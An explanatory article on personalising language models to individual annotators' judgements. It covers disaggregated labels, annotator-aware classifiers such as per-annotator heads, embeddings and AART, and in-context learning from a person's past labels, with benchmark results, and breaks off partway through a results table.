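# Personalising language models to individual users by learning from their own labels

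## Labels, annotators and the people a model serves

Personalising a language model from labels means training it to predict how one person would judge a text, using judgements that person has already made. A label is a judgement recorded in a form a computer can learn from, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment, a number on a scale, or a preference for one of two replies. The people who supply labels are called annotators. Developers show a model many texts with their labels and adjust it until its outputs match the labels, so this training cannot teach the model anything the labels leave out.

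Comment filters and chat assistants both depend heavily on such labels. A comment filter is a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, and it hides the comments it classes as toxic. A chat assistant writes replies, and its developers train it partly with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between replies and scores new ones. For both, developers often ask several annotators about the same item and then merge their answers. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes merging labels into a single "gold standard" as the dominant paradigm in the field. A personalised model starts from the individual labels, before they are merged.

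### How one comment comes to have five labels

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Every comment got five ratings, a number chosen from a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. In the pilot, the share of people who found a comment toxic had settled to within 10% of its final value for 37% of the comments after two ratings and for 78% after five. Further ratings added little. This is a sensible way to decide how many people are needed to estimate an average, but it doesn't show how many labels are needed to learn one person's judgements.

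All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. This somewhat overstates everyday disagreement, because the researchers deliberately included more comments that people were likely to dispute, and a five-point scale leaves more room to differ than a yes-or-no choice.

Labels collected in this way form a table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator, and most of the cells are empty. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) uses one such table, the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators judged whether posts from the social network Gab contained hate speech. It has 27,665 posts and 86,529 labels, about three per post, so roughly 17% of the cells are filled. Researchers call labels in this form disaggregated. They can merge the columns into one, usually by majority vote but sometimes by averaging or by asking an expert to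 settle disputes.

When different annotators label different sentences, a majority vote can produce contradictory labels. Suppose two sentences contain the same phrase, and a different group of annotators sees each one. Most of the first group find the phrase offensive, and most of the second do not. As Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out, the vote then marks the first sentence as hate speech and the second as harmless. These labels contradict each other even if every annotator was consistent, and a model trained on them has to treat the contradiction as noise.

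### Three targets from the same five labels

Suppose three of five hypothetical annotators, Ana, Ben and Carla, call a comment toxic, but Dev and Eli do not. Real comments also produce such splits. In the data of Kumar and colleagues, a tweet mocking somebody as a weirdo who makes memes all day received two ratings of "very toxic" and one each of "moderately toxic", "slightly toxic" and "not at all toxic". If "moderately toxic" and above counts as toxic, the split is three to two.

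Write 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic, and the five answers are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. A developer can train a model on them in three ways:

- The majority label is 1, because three is more than two.
- The soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer: 3/5 = 0.6 for toxic and 0.4 for not toxic.
- The individual labels are the five answers themselves, each with its annotator's name attached.

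Anyone who has the individual labels can work out the soft label, and anyone who has the soft label can work out the majority label. Neither step runs backwards. A soft label of 0.6 fits ten different sets of three people out of five, and a majority label of 1 fits sixteen different patterns of answers, from a bare three to all five. (Soft labels need not come from counting. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats annotators as voters, notes that developers can also ask each annotator for probabilities directly.)

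A model that always gives the majority label is right for Ana, Ben and Carla and wrong for Dev and Eli, an error rate of 40%. Better training cannot lower that rate, because a single answer can match at most three of the five people. A soft label of 0.6 describes the group exactly, but it doesn't help Dev either. A filter must either show the comment or hide it, and the model outputs 0.6 whether Dev or Ana is reading.

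A research competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) built this difference into two tasks on the same datasets. In Task A, teams predicted the soft label of each text. In Task B, they predicted each named annotator's answer. One item was a reply of "hi" to a greeting, which four people had rated for sarcasm on a scale of one to six. Their ratings were 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the soft label put 0.5 on 1 and 0.25 each on 2 and 3. Anyone who knows each annotator's rating can calculate the soft label by counting, but the soft label alone may not be enough to work out who gave which rating. Two of the teams predicted every annotator's answer first and derived the soft label from those predictions.

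An ordinary classifier estimates P(y | x), the probability of label y given the text x. A personalised, or annotator-conditioned, classifier also takes in something about who is judging the text, and estimates P(y | x, a), the probability of label y given the text x and the annotator a. P(y | x) is the average of P(y | x, a) over the annotators. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the individual probabilities are rarely exactly 0 or 1. If Ana, Ben and Carla would each call the comment toxic with probability 0.9, and Dev and Eli each with probability 0.15, the average is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.15) / 5 = 0.6.

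The same 0.6 could also arise by chance if all five annotators had an identical 0.6 probability of saying "toxic". In that case P(y | x, a) equals P(y | x), and knowing who the annotator is doesn't help predict the label. Telling the two situations apart requires labels from each person on many comments, and even then a stable difference might reflect a considered view or a bad habit. The case for personalisation therefore depends on people differing in ways that repeat from text to text.

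### Annotators, users, ratings and choices

An annotator is a person whose labels are in the training data, and a user is a person whom the finished model serves. Sometimes they are the same person, as when somebody marks a few comments to set up a filter, but usually they are not. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 40% of participants were between 25 and 34 and only 3% were 65 or older, an age mix unlike that of a local newspaper's readers. If Dev installs the filter, the training data already contains his labels. If Farah installs it, having labelled nothing, no *a* in the training data stands for her. The model must then get some labels from her, base its predictions on what is known of people who resemble her, or fall back on P(y | x). A model can therefore predict its annotators' labels very well and still be of little use to the public.

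Labels also differ in whether they rate one text or compare two. An absolute rating might record how toxic a comment is, while a choice might record which of two replies a person thinks is better. The notation covers both, since x can stand for a question together with two replies and y for the reply that the person picked. Absolute ratings mix a person's opinion with the way that person uses the scale, so Ana's "very toxic" and Ben's "moderately toxic" may express the same view. Choices avoid this problem but don't show how good or bad each text is, so somebody who picks the first reply may like both or find both useless. A filter needs that information because it hides comments above a certain level of toxicity. For chat assistants, developers mostly collect choices.

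### From removing error to keeping the difference

Statisticians were modelling individual annotators long before language models were personalised. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer errs when compiling patient records, even when the true answer is unknown. According to *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020), the data came from five anaesthetists who rated the pre-surgery health of 45 patients on a four-point scale, working from a standard form. One of the five rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart.

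The model assumes that every item has one true category, which nobody observes. Its unknown parameters are how common each category is and an error matrix for each annotator, which gives the probability that the annotator chooses each possible label for an item of a given true category. To estimate them, the method starts with a guess at the true categories and uses it to calculate the error matrices. It then uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

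Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a small example in which the model's most probable label differs from the majority vote. Items belong to category 1 or 2, with 20% in category 1, and three annotators label one item 1, 1 and 2. The first annotator answers "1" for 75% of true 1s and 40% of true 2s, and the second does so for 65% and 30%. The third is more reliable, and answers "2" for 10% of true 1s and 80% of true 2s. Multiplying the chances gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Scaled to add up to one, these give probabilities of 0.11 for category 1 and 0.89 for category 2.

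Such a probability differs from a soft label, though the two are easy to confuse. If toxic and harmless comments are equally common and each of the five annotators is right 80% of the time, Dev's and Eli's answers cancel two of the other three. That leaves one net vote for "toxic", so the probability that the comment is truly toxic is 0.8. If fifty such annotators split thirty to twenty, the soft label is still 0.6, but ten net votes remain. The odds in favour of "toxic" rise to about a million to one, which means that under these assumptions the twenty dissenters are mistaken.

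Assuming one true answer is reasonable for the anaesthetists, and research on such methods remains active. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses Dawid and Skene's model as a baseline, along with descendants such as GLAD, which adds a difficulty for each item, and MACE, which is designed to identify annotators who answer at random. The assumption is harder to defend for a judgement like toxicity. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues object that these methods model differences between annotators only to reach a single answer, and so hide how much people disagreed. Their own model predicts each annotator's label separately, but in their main tests they combined these predictions by vote and scored the result against the majority label. Personalisation omits the vote and uses the prediction of Dev's own label to serve Dev.

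Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the two traditions into one formula. In the older view, each item has a true value μ, and any departure from it is error. In the newer one, each annotator has a personal truth for the item, μ + δ, where δ is that person's stable departure from the shared reading, and error is whatever makes their label differ from their personal truth. Dawid and Skene's model omits δ, the quantity a personalised model has to learn. Researchers who hold that such differences between annotators can be legitimate, and belong in the data, call their position perspectivism.

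### What a user would gain

The best-known comment scorer is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment partly as one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion", but does not specify who. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw showed each comment to between three and ten raters, or occasionally many more, so that models could learn the probability that an individual would find it toxic. This probability is a soft label that is the same for every reader.

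The simplest way to personalise such a score is to let each reader choose the cut-off above which the filter hides comments. When Kumar and colleagues tried this on their survey data, the best single cut-off for everyone matched people's own wishes about which comments to see 37% of the time, while a separate cut-off for each person raised the average to 68%. The gain is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the cut-offs to maximise the F1 score (which balances missed comments against false alarms) rather than accuracy, and simply reversing every decision made with the single cut-off would have matched people's wishes 63% of the time. They also report no test on new comments, so they seem to have tested each person's cut-off on the same few ratings they used to choose it.

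A cut-off also leaves the comments in the same order for everybody, and more data would not change that. Perspective scored "holy shit, you are perfect!" at 0.83, although none of the comment's raters found it toxic at all. A reader who does not mind swearing would have to raise the cut-off above 0.83 to see it, and would then also see every insult with a lower score. An estimate of P(y | x, a) can rank the comments differently for each reader, so a filter could show this reader the swearing and hide the insults, and do the opposite for someone else.

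A chat assistant's user sees only the reply and has no list of comments to sort. Suppose the five annotators compare two answers to someone who asks whether to accept a job offer. One gives a clear recommendation, which Dev and Eli prefer, and the other gives a long list of considerations, which Ana, Ben and Carla prefer. A reward model trained on the majority's choice scores lists higher, so training with it pushes the assistant towards lists for everyone. With a per-user reward, which scores each reply as a particular user would judge it, the assistant could give Dev the recommendation he wanted. The benefit is clearest for length, tone and directness, since facts, such as whether the salary offered is above the going rate, are the same for every user.

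## Classifiers that take the annotator's identity as an input

To predict different labels for Ana and Dev, a classifier needs some part that represents each of them. Most designs build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller "base" version. Twelve layers then adjust each vector based on the others. Each text starts with a special token, and a small final layer, the head, turns that token's last vector into a probability for each label. A designer can add information about the annotator before the twelve layers, after them or in the head, and this choice limits what the model can learn about a person.

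### An ID written into the text

The simplest design only adds the annotator's number to the text, so that the model receives "37" along with the comment. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this as a baseline, and it usually made predictions worse. On a dataset of tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19, which 819 people had marked as offensive or not, accuracy fell from 75% with the text alone to 65% with the ID added. The design still appeals to researchers because a single model covers everybody, but *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) warns that an ID alone may not capture what is particular to each annotator.

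Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, instead added a new token to the model's vocabulary for each annotator and appended it to the text. On the same collection of tweets, this "user token" raised the macro F1 score from 73.0 to 77.7. (Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.) User tokens probably work better than ordinary ID numbers because BERT breaks a number into pieces that also appear in other people's IDs and in the tweets. A user token has its own vector, which only that person's labels adjust.

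### One head per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues left the text unchanged and gave each annotator a separate output. They compared three ways of doing this on the Gab Hate Corpus, which has 18 annotators. The ensemble is 18 copies of BERT, each trained on one person's labels. The multi-label model is a single BERT with one final layer that produces all 18 answers at once. The multi-task model also uses a single BERT but adds 18 heads, each of which turns the 768 numbers BERT produces to represent the text into one annotator's probability of "hate". For each post, training counts only the errors of the heads whose annotators labelled it. These errors also adjust the shared BERT, so a head benefits from posts its annotator never saw.

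The multi-task model predicted individual labels best, with an F1 score of 63.2, against 60.9 for the ensemble and 60.7 for the multi-label model. It also trained in 22 minutes, while the ensemble took 158. But Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues scored their text-only model only against the majority label, so these results don't show how much using the annotator's identity improved predictions of individual labels. Sarumi and colleagues made that comparison on the same corpus. They calculated F1 differently, so their scores can only be compared with each other. Their text-only model scored 68.5, separate heads 70.5 and user tokens 76.5. The encoder may explain part of the gap between heads and tokens, because the heads ran on BERT and the user tokens on SBERT, a later model.

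Heads work poorly for people who have labelled few examples. GoEmotions is a collection of Reddit comments in which 82 annotators marked emotions. In its training data, 29 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels and six had fewer than 100. Each emotion is also rare. The average annotator marked fear in only 1.6% of comments, so somebody with 100 labels would have marked it once or twice, and some annotators had no positive examples of a particular emotion. The shared encoder can represent the comment well, but each head must learn from its own annotator's labels which of the encoder's 768 numbers indicate fear.

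After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues dropped the 29 annotators, the multi-task model beat the ordinary classifier on four of six emotions, up from two. The margins were small compared with the variation between runs, and the models were again tested against the majority label. Dropping annotators also doesn't solve the problem when the aim is to serve those same people.

### A learned embedding for each annotator

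An annotator embedding is a vector that stands for one person, and all annotators share the same head. In the version by Deng and colleagues, training looks for the model parameters θ that make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible:

θ* = argmax Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ; θ)

The sum runs over labels instead of texts, so a comment with five labels counts as five training examples, each paired with its annotator. The parameters θ include the embeddings, so whenever the model gives too low a probability to a label Dev chose, training adjusts his embedding along with the rest of the model.

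The embedding joins the text before BERT's first layer. Let c be the vector of the special token in front of the text, s the average of the text's token vectors and e the annotator's embedding. The model replaces c with c + αe, where α is a single number that decides how far the embedding shifts the text's representation:

α = (Wₛs) · (Wₐe)

Wₛ and Wₐ are learned matrices, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Because α depends on the text as well as the person, the same embedding can matter a lot for one comment and hardly at all for another.

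A small case shows the effect. Cut the 768 numbers to two, leave out the twelve layers, and let both matrices leave vectors as they are. Take a comment with c = (1, 1) and s = (1, 2), and let the score for "toxic" be the first number minus the second, which the logistic function turns into a probability. From the text alone the score is 0 and the probability 0.5. With the embeddings, the results differ:

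- Ana's embedding is (1, 0), so α = 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. The vector becomes (2, 1), the score is 1 and the probability of "toxic" is 0.73.
- Dev's embedding is (0, 1), so α = 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The vector becomes (1, 3), the score is −2 and the probability is 0.12.

The model labels the comment toxic for Ana and harmless for Dev. For another comment with s = (1, 0), Dev's α would be 0 and he would get the text-only answer. (The formula has an odd property: if every sign in an embedding flips, α flips too and the shift stays the same. The model therefore cannot use opposite embeddings for people with opposite tastes.)

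Deng and colleagues also tried adding the embedding without the weight α. On a sentiment dataset, accuracy with annotator embeddings was 60% with the weight and 46% without it. On their other datasets, the weight raised accuracy by about three points at most, and on the offensive tweets it lowered it by one point.

### An average of the labels a person gave elsewhere

A person's past labels can also serve directly as a description of that person. Deng and colleagues gave each possible label a learned vector v, and built an "annotation embedding" from the labels that an annotator had given to other texts:

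n = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ v(yₖ), summed over every training text k except the current one

Here K is the number of training texts the person labelled. The sum leaves out the current text because its label is what the model has to predict. At test time the average covers all K labels. The model then weights n and adds it to c in the same way as an annotator embedding.

If Dev called two of ten comments toxic, his annotation embedding is 0.2 × v(toxic) + 0.8 × v(not toxic). Someone who called two different comments out of ten toxic would have the same embedding. An annotation embedding can therefore record that a person is strict, or keeps to the middle of a scale, but not what the person is strict about.

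The composite embedding of Sarumi and colleagues retains some of that information. They encode the texts a person labelled positive and average the encodings, then do the same for the texts labelled negative. The two averages are joined to form the starting value for that person's token. On most of their seven datasets, this did no better than using the text alone. Combined with an ordinary user token, though, it gave the best result on the three datasets where annotators agreed most. They suggest that an average of past labels is more informative when people largely agree.

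The evidence for that explanation comes mainly from one dataset, Social Chemistry, in which Reddit users judge whether somebody behaved badly. The combination scored 60.4 there, against 58.5 for the user token, but led by 0.4 points or less on the other two datasets. Social Chemistry also had the fewest labels per person, about 47, and a good starting value should help most when there is little data to improve on it.

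### What the embeddings gained on eight datasets

Deng and colleagues tested their embeddings on TID-8, a benchmark they assembled from eight existing datasets. The table gives the results for BERT base, averaged over ten runs. Accuracy is the percentage of individual labels that the model predicted exactly. The same annotators appear in training and testing.

| Dataset and judgement | Labels (train / test) | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Text only | ID in text | Annotator embedding | Annotation embedding | Both |
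|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends QIA: meaning of indirect answers | 4,400 / 600 | 3 | 1,873 | 61.8 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 61.7 | 62.0 |
| Pejorative: insulting use of words | 1,500 / 700 | 3 | 724 | 67.5 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| HS-Brexit: hate speech | 4,700 / 1,000 | 6 | 952 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| MultiDomain Agreement: offensive tweets | 33,000 / 11,000 | 819 | 60 | 75.1 | 64.8 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
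| GoEmotions: emotion in four groups | 136,000 / 58,000 | 82 | 2,361 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| Humor: which of two texts is funnier | 99,000 / 42,000 | 1,059 | 133 | 54.3 | 52.1 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| CommitmentBank: whether one text implies another | 7,800 / 3,700 | 496 | 24 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Sentiment Analysis: five-point sentiment | 59,000 / 1,400 | 1,481 | 41 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 64.6 |

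One sentence in the sentiment data describes readers who had faced blatant discrimination because of their age. Four annotators rated it −1, 0, −2 and −2 on a scale from −2 to 2. The text-only model predicted −1 for all four and was right once. The model with both embeddings predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2 and was right three times.

Using a larger encoder did not make up for leaving out the annotator's identity. On GoEmotions, BERT-large reached 62.9% from the text alone, practically the same as BERT-base. Modelling the text better doesn't help when the remaining errors come from differences between annotators.

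The gains were largest for sentiment and emotion, and humour also improved by four points. Deng and colleagues attribute this to how much such reactions depend on an individual's personality and ways of thinking. Their results on GoEmotions and Humor fit this explanation, because the annotator embedding beat the annotation embedding, which can encode only how often a person used each label. The annotation embedding did better on the offensive tweets, perhaps because people with similar political attitudes call tweets offensive about equally often. But the datasets also differ in how many labels each person gave and how many answers they could choose from, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of subject matter.

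Some of the improvement comes from people's habits in using the rating scale. Deng and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the text and always predicts a person's most frequent label. On the sentiment data it scored 49.5%, more than the text-only model. On the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected, 20 from each person, the text-only model scored 53.2%, the habit baseline 55.4%, and the model with both embeddings 58.6%. Somebody who wants a filter would benefit from the full 5.4-point gain over the text-only model, but only about three points of it are beyond the habit baseline. On GoEmotions, the habit baseline scored only 41%.

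The datasets with few annotators gained little or nothing because their annotators rarely disagreed. In Friends QIA, they disagreed about only four of some 5,600 texts, and in Pejorative about 8%. When people nearly always agree, an embedding can capture little, and its extra parameters let the model fit noise.

Even the good results come from a fairly easy test. For GoEmotions, Humor and two other datasets, Deng and colleagues split each annotator's labels 70/30 between training and test, so a test comment may already have appeared in training with somebody else's label. A comment filter mostly has to classify comments that nobody has labelled. The embeddings also did no better than the text alone for annotators who were not in the training data.

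### Adding the annotator after the encoder

A later design is simpler than the weighted embeddings and copes better with people who labelled little. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, call it AART, for Annotator Aware Representations for Texts. BERT or a similar encoder first turns the text into a finished vector e(x). The model then adds the annotator's embedding f(a), with no weight, and passes the sum e(x) + f(a) to a head that everybody shares. Training adjusts the encoder, the embeddings and the head together, to reduce a loss with three parts:

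L = L_CE + λ Σ ‖f(a)‖ + β Σ L_C

L_CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the labels people chose. The middle term grows with the length of the embeddings, so minimising it pulls them towards zero. L_C is a contrastive loss that draws two annotators' embeddings together if they gave the same text the same label and pushes them apart if they gave it different labels. The constants λ and β weight the last two terms.

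The pull towards zero matters most for people with few labels. If Dev has labelled only three comments, his embedding stays near zero and his predictions stay close to those of the shared classifier. A separate head for Dev would not default to the shared classifier's predictions in this way.

Mokhberian and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each annotator and averaged the scores, so that a person with ten labels counted as much as one with a thousand. On the offensive tweets, separate heads scored 61.9, a classifier trained on majority labels 66.8 and AART 69.7. The order was the same on a corpus of irony and on a set of tweets rated for offensiveness. When the researchers pooled all labels, which favours prolific annotators, the heads beat the majority-trained classifier on the offensive tweets by 74.2 to 72.0, so they evidently predicted the labels of prolific annotators better than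 those of the rest.

They also compared the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority to the other annotators. On the rated tweets, the classifier trained on majority labels was 0.20 less accurate for that quarter than for the others. The gap was 0.04 with separate heads and 0.05 with AART.

AART's simplicity has a drawback that these scores don't measure. Mokhberian and colleagues describe the head as a single fully connected layer. If that layer acts directly on the sum e(x) + f(a), the score for "toxic" is w · (e(x) + f(a)) + b, which equals w · e(x) + b plus w · f(a). The last term is the same for every text. For yes-or-no labels, AART then only gives each annotator a personal cut-off on one shared score. It can learn that Dev is more lenient than Ana, but it ranks the comments in the same order for both. Separate heads can rank them differently because each has its own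 w. A user token or embedding that enters before BERT's layers can too, because the layers mix it with the text.

The same limit affects one of Mokhberian and colleagues' checks. They added artificial annotators, half of whom always gave the majority label and half of whom always contradicted it, and the two groups occupied clearly separate regions of the embedding space. The contrastive loss alone would produce this separation. A personal cut-off still couldn't reproduce the labels of someone who contradicts the majority on every text. AART nevertheless did best for the average annotator, which suggests that, with a few dozen labels per person, much of what a model can learn is how strict each annotator is in general.

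### More people or more labels from each

A developer with a fixed budget can recruit more annotators or ask each one for more labels. Sarumi and colleagues split their seven datasets into about 3,000 subsets with different numbers of annotators and labels, and measured how much each annotator model outperformed a text-only model. The improvement correlated most strongly with the number of labels per annotator, at 0.47. Its correlation with the number of annotators was only 0.16 in subsets with up to 18 annotators, and was not significant in larger ones. On most datasets, the gains levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per annotator.

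Ten thousand labels would thus probably be more useful as 200 from each of fifty people than as 20 from each of five hundred. The opposite would be better for estimating average opinion. However, a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in improvement, so a couple of hundred labels per person is a rough guide rather than a threshold.

It also matters which texts a person labels. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), Kanclerz and colleagues found in 2021 that even a few of a person's labels on highly controversial texts were enough for a personalised model to beat a general one by a clear margin. This makes sense, since a label on a comment that everyone considers toxic doesn't show how one annotator differs from another.

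*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also suggests that personalisation needs many labels. It examines tasks in which four annotators judged pairs of sentences and explained their choices. In a single answer, the content of the sentences obscured most of what was particular to the annotator. Stable patterns appeared only after the researchers had reduced the influence of the content and combined many answers from the same person. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) captured these patterns better than instructions in a prompt. The best results came from training that contrasted the target annotator's response with other people's valid responses to the same sentences.

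The designs have also grown more elaborate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that embeddings can scale to thousands of annotators who each labelled few texts, which separate heads cannot do. Some models add demographic information to the embedding, as jury learning did in 2022 to predict individual votes. The survey also describes a 2025 design by Ignatev and colleagues that uses a hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) instead of stored embeddings. The hypernetwork generates a small set of changes to the language model for each annotator. These changes can affect how the model processes a text, so the design avoids AART's limitation.

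### Groups formed by agreement

Another remedy for sparse labels is to pool people with similar judgements, but this requires a way to decide who is similar. Demographic groups can be a poor guide. For HS-Brexit, three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people from outside that community labelled the same tweets. When one tweet declared that Islam had no place in Europe, one of the three Muslim annotators and two of the other three called it hate speech.

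*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups annotators using only their labels and an anonymous ID for each person. For each pair of annotators, the method calculates Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, on the texts both labelled. If two people agree on 80% of texts where chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The distance between them is one minus kappa, here 0.4. For tasks that allow several labels per text, a measure of overlap between sets of labels replaces kappa. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the annotators into groups, usually three. A majority vote within each group gives each text one label, and the model learns to predict these group labels instead of individual annotators' labels.

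The method works only if annotators have labelled enough of the same texts. In a dataset like Sentiment Analysis, with 1,481 annotators and about 41 labels each, most pairs of annotators would share few texts or none, and the distance between them would be unreliable or undefined.

Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In most of them every annotator had labelled every text, so each person formed a group of one and clustering changed nothing. That left 15 datasets on which to compare individuals and groups. Using one head per group instead of one per annotator raised the F1 score on 11 of them and lowered it on four. Grouping can help when some annotators label much less than others, as in the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, where one of the eleven annotators supplied 46% of the labels and another only 4%. On that data, separate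 heads scored 25.1 and group heads scored 62.5.

Such a large jump calls for caution, because some of the models in the comparison seem to have learned almost nothing. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of the texts are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would give a macro F1 score of about 26.5, which is what the model trained on majority labels scored. The Pidgin scores for majority training and separate heads are also close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Better training might have closed much of the gap without any grouping.

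Belay and colleagues combined the groups' predictions by vote and scored all their models against the majority label. Their results show that grouping can improve predictions of that label, but not that it predicts any one person's label better than an embedding would. The risk for Dev is that whenever most of his group disagrees with him about a comment, the model learns their label instead of his.

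## Language models that read a person's past labels in the prompt

Most of the designs above store what they have learned about Dev in numbers set during training, such as a head, a token or an embedding. A large language model can instead read his labels. Developers train such a model on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, and it then continues the text it receives, called the prompt. If the prompt lists twenty comments, each followed by Dev's label, and ends with a twenty-first comment, the natural continuation is the label Dev would give. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters stay the same, and everything specific to Dev is in the prompt.

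In the notation used earlier, a list of k labelled texts takes the place of the annotator a, and the model estimates

P(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ))

The same model only needs Ana's list to predict her labels. If Dev changes his mind about swearing, adding a few new labels to the prompt affects the next prediction. The drawback is that the model has to process each person's whole list to predict their labels.

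### How a few examples change a prediction

Suppose half of readers are strict and half are lenient. Strict readers call a comment with swearing toxic 90% of the time, and lenient readers do so 20% of the time. Without any of Dev's labels, the best estimate of the probability that he will call such a comment toxic is 0.55. If Dev calls one harmless, the odds that he is lenient rise from 1:1 to 8:1, because lenient readers give that answer 80% of the time and strict readers 10%. The estimate for the next one falls to (8 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9) / 9 = 0.28. After a second "harmless" label, the odds are 64:1 and the estimate is 0.21.

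A language model doesn't carry out this sum explicitly, but a good one should arrive at similar probabilities. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability in-context steerability and distinguishes it from the more familiar use of examples to show a model what task to do. A few translated sentences in a prompt bring out a skill the model already has, while Dev's labels give it information about Dev that it could not have known.

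The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant seems to weaken this ability. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, which have only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which have also learned to follow requests. On tasks such as predicting one person's survey answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. This may be because instruction tuning leaves a model with expectations too strong for examples to override, an explanation the researchers suggest but did not test. Such a model might start at 0.95 for a comment with swearing and stay close to that whatever Dev had answered before.

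Spectrum tuning is their remedy. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, kept some back for testing, and trained pretrained models further on the rest. In many of the tasks, all the answers in a training sequence come from one person. Each sequence usually begins with a description z of the task, followed by examples in random order, and the training counts errors only on the answers:

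L = −Σₖ log P(yₖ | z, x₁, y₁, …, xₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁, xₖ)

For the first answer, the model has only the description and the first text, so it does best by predicting how answers are distributed across people in general. For every later answer, it can reduce the loss by using the same person's earlier answers. The next sequence comes from a different person, so memorising one person's tastes helps little, and the model has to learn how to infer tastes from examples. Researchers call this meta-learning.

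On tasks from sources left out of training, spectrum tuning gave a lower loss than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, meaning that it assigned better probabilities to the answers. Accuracy, which depends only on the model's top answer, rose in three comparisons, fell in two and did not change significantly in the other ten.

### Four datasets and a simple baseline

Leonardelli and colleagues organised the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The test texts were new, so no system could have seen another person's label for the same text, unlike in some of the TID-8 tests.

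For yes-or-no labels, the error in Task B (predicting each annotator's answer) is the share of answers a system gets wrong. For ratings, it is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the length of the scale. For example, four people rated the reply "hi" 1, 3, 1 and 2 for sarcasm. A system that predicts 1 for everybody is off by 0, 2, 0 and 1, or 0.75 on average. The scale from 1 to 6 is five steps long, so the error is 0.15.

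Task A compares the predicted distribution of labels with the actual one. For yes-or-no labels, the measure adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. For ratings, it is the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If a model puts all the probability on 1 for the "hi" reply, a quarter of it has to move one step and another quarter two steps, so the distance is 0.75.

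*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), the overall winner, combined in-context examples with spectrum tuning and further training. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), which came second, put examples into the prompts of existing chat models without training them. *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025) built a much smaller classifier of the BERT family, which did best on the two datasets with only four annotators. The table gives errors in Task B, where lower is better.

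| Dataset and judgement | Annotators | Training labels per annotator | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most frequent label | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus: sarcasm from 1 to 6 | 872 | 29 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
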